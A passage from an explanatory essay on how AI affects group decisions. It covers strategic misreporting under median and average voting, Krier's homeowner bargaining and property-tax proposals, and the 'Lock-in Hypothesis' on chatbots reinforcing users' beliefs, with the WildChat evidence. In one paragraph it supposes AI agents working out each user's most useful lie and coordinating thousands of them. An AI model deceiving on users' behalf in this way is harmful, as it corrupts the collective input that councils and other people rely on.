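| All honest | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Eva exaggerates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 30 |

If the council uses the average, Eva's exaggeration moves the result from 30 to 40, closer to the 50 she wants. Ana then has a reason to say 0, and soon the council knows little about what anyone thinks. The median, the middle answer, stays at 30 however high Eva's answer is. She could move it only by giving an answer below 30, which would move it further from the 50 she wants. Nobody can gain by lying as long as each resident prefers results closer to her own figure.

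The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how far an answer is from the middle. If Eva has run a shelter for twenty years and says 50 for good reasons, those reasons don't affect the result unless she persuades Ana, Ben or Chloe to go above 30. The method also requires options that lie along a single line. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, for choices among three or more options in general, any voting rule without a random element will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences, unless one person decides alone or some options can never win. The result covers the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, although people may rarely know enough about others' rankings to benefit from misreporting their own.

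Krier proposes a way to get homeowners to say honestly what payment they would accept when a developer wants to build in their neighbourhood. The homeowners form a club, and each privately enters her lowest acceptable payment. Software combines these figures into a single offer that pays every homeowner the same amount. Krier argues that exaggerating a figure can only make the deal fail, but that depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000, and the club asks for €30,000 each so that nobody loses out. If the developer would pay up to €150,000 in total, the third owner could claim to need €45,000 and get it. Owners would lose nothing by being honest if the developer named a price first and the club only said yes or no.

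Krier would also regularly tax owners on whatever value they claim for their property, which makes exaggeration expensive. Unfortunately, a widow who honestly would not leave her house for less than a fortune would pay the same tax as someone who exaggerated to that amount.

In a survey of a million people, one person's exaggeration hardly moves the average, so few would bother. AI agents could remove that protection by working out the most useful lie for each user and coordinating thousands of these lies. They could also make sincere messages less informative. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI has made it trivial to send tailored job applications, so an application is no longer much evidence of interest in the job. A letter to the council could likewise lose its value as a sign of concern. Records of behaviour are harder to fake than opinions, but people can change their behaviour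 once they know a rule depends on it.

### Advice that comes back as opinion

A central body faces another difficulty if people take advice from the same AI system that collects their views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added confidence, and then learn them again from people who have become surer. A landlord may half believe that tenants with pets cause more damage. If a chatbot has learned this belief from many landlords and repeats it to him, he may take the answer as independent confirmation. A later version of the chatbot then learns from his next conversation. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

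Qiu and colleagues model one AI adviser and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The users receive fresh evidence of their own at every step but do not talk to one another. Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy. The group is certain to miss the truth if

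*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and old evidence is counted so many times that it overwhelms the new. The condition for this failure is easy to meet if the weights stay the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that they may not, since a poll of five million strangers can influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

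They also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an authority about disputed questions, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The agents believed the authority was an expert, but it was only summarising their own views. On all four questions, the agents converged near one extreme. This shows how a loop could work, but the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the world.

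The real-world data are mixed. WildChat is a collection of about 838,000 chatbot conversations by 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in these users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other measures mostly gave the same result. Among the most active 1% of users, all six analyses linked updates to less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

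Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure also covers what people wrote about rather than what they believed, so users could mention fewer moral topics while disagreeing about them as much as before. A model can also draw on sources other than its users, people can check its answers, and some may use it to explore unfamiliar ideas. The loop is plausible enough to guard against, but nobody has yet shown that it has locked a real population into a belief.

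A central body could ask people for their views before advising them, and withhold advice from a randomly chosen comparison group, to distinguish real agreement from its own influence. Qiu and colleagues suggest similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

Decentralised bargaining would need such checks too. Krier expects many personal agents to be built from a few common models, so thousands of separate deals over noise or building plans could share one model's slant. Each town would see only its own deals, so someone would have to compare deals across towns to notice the slant.
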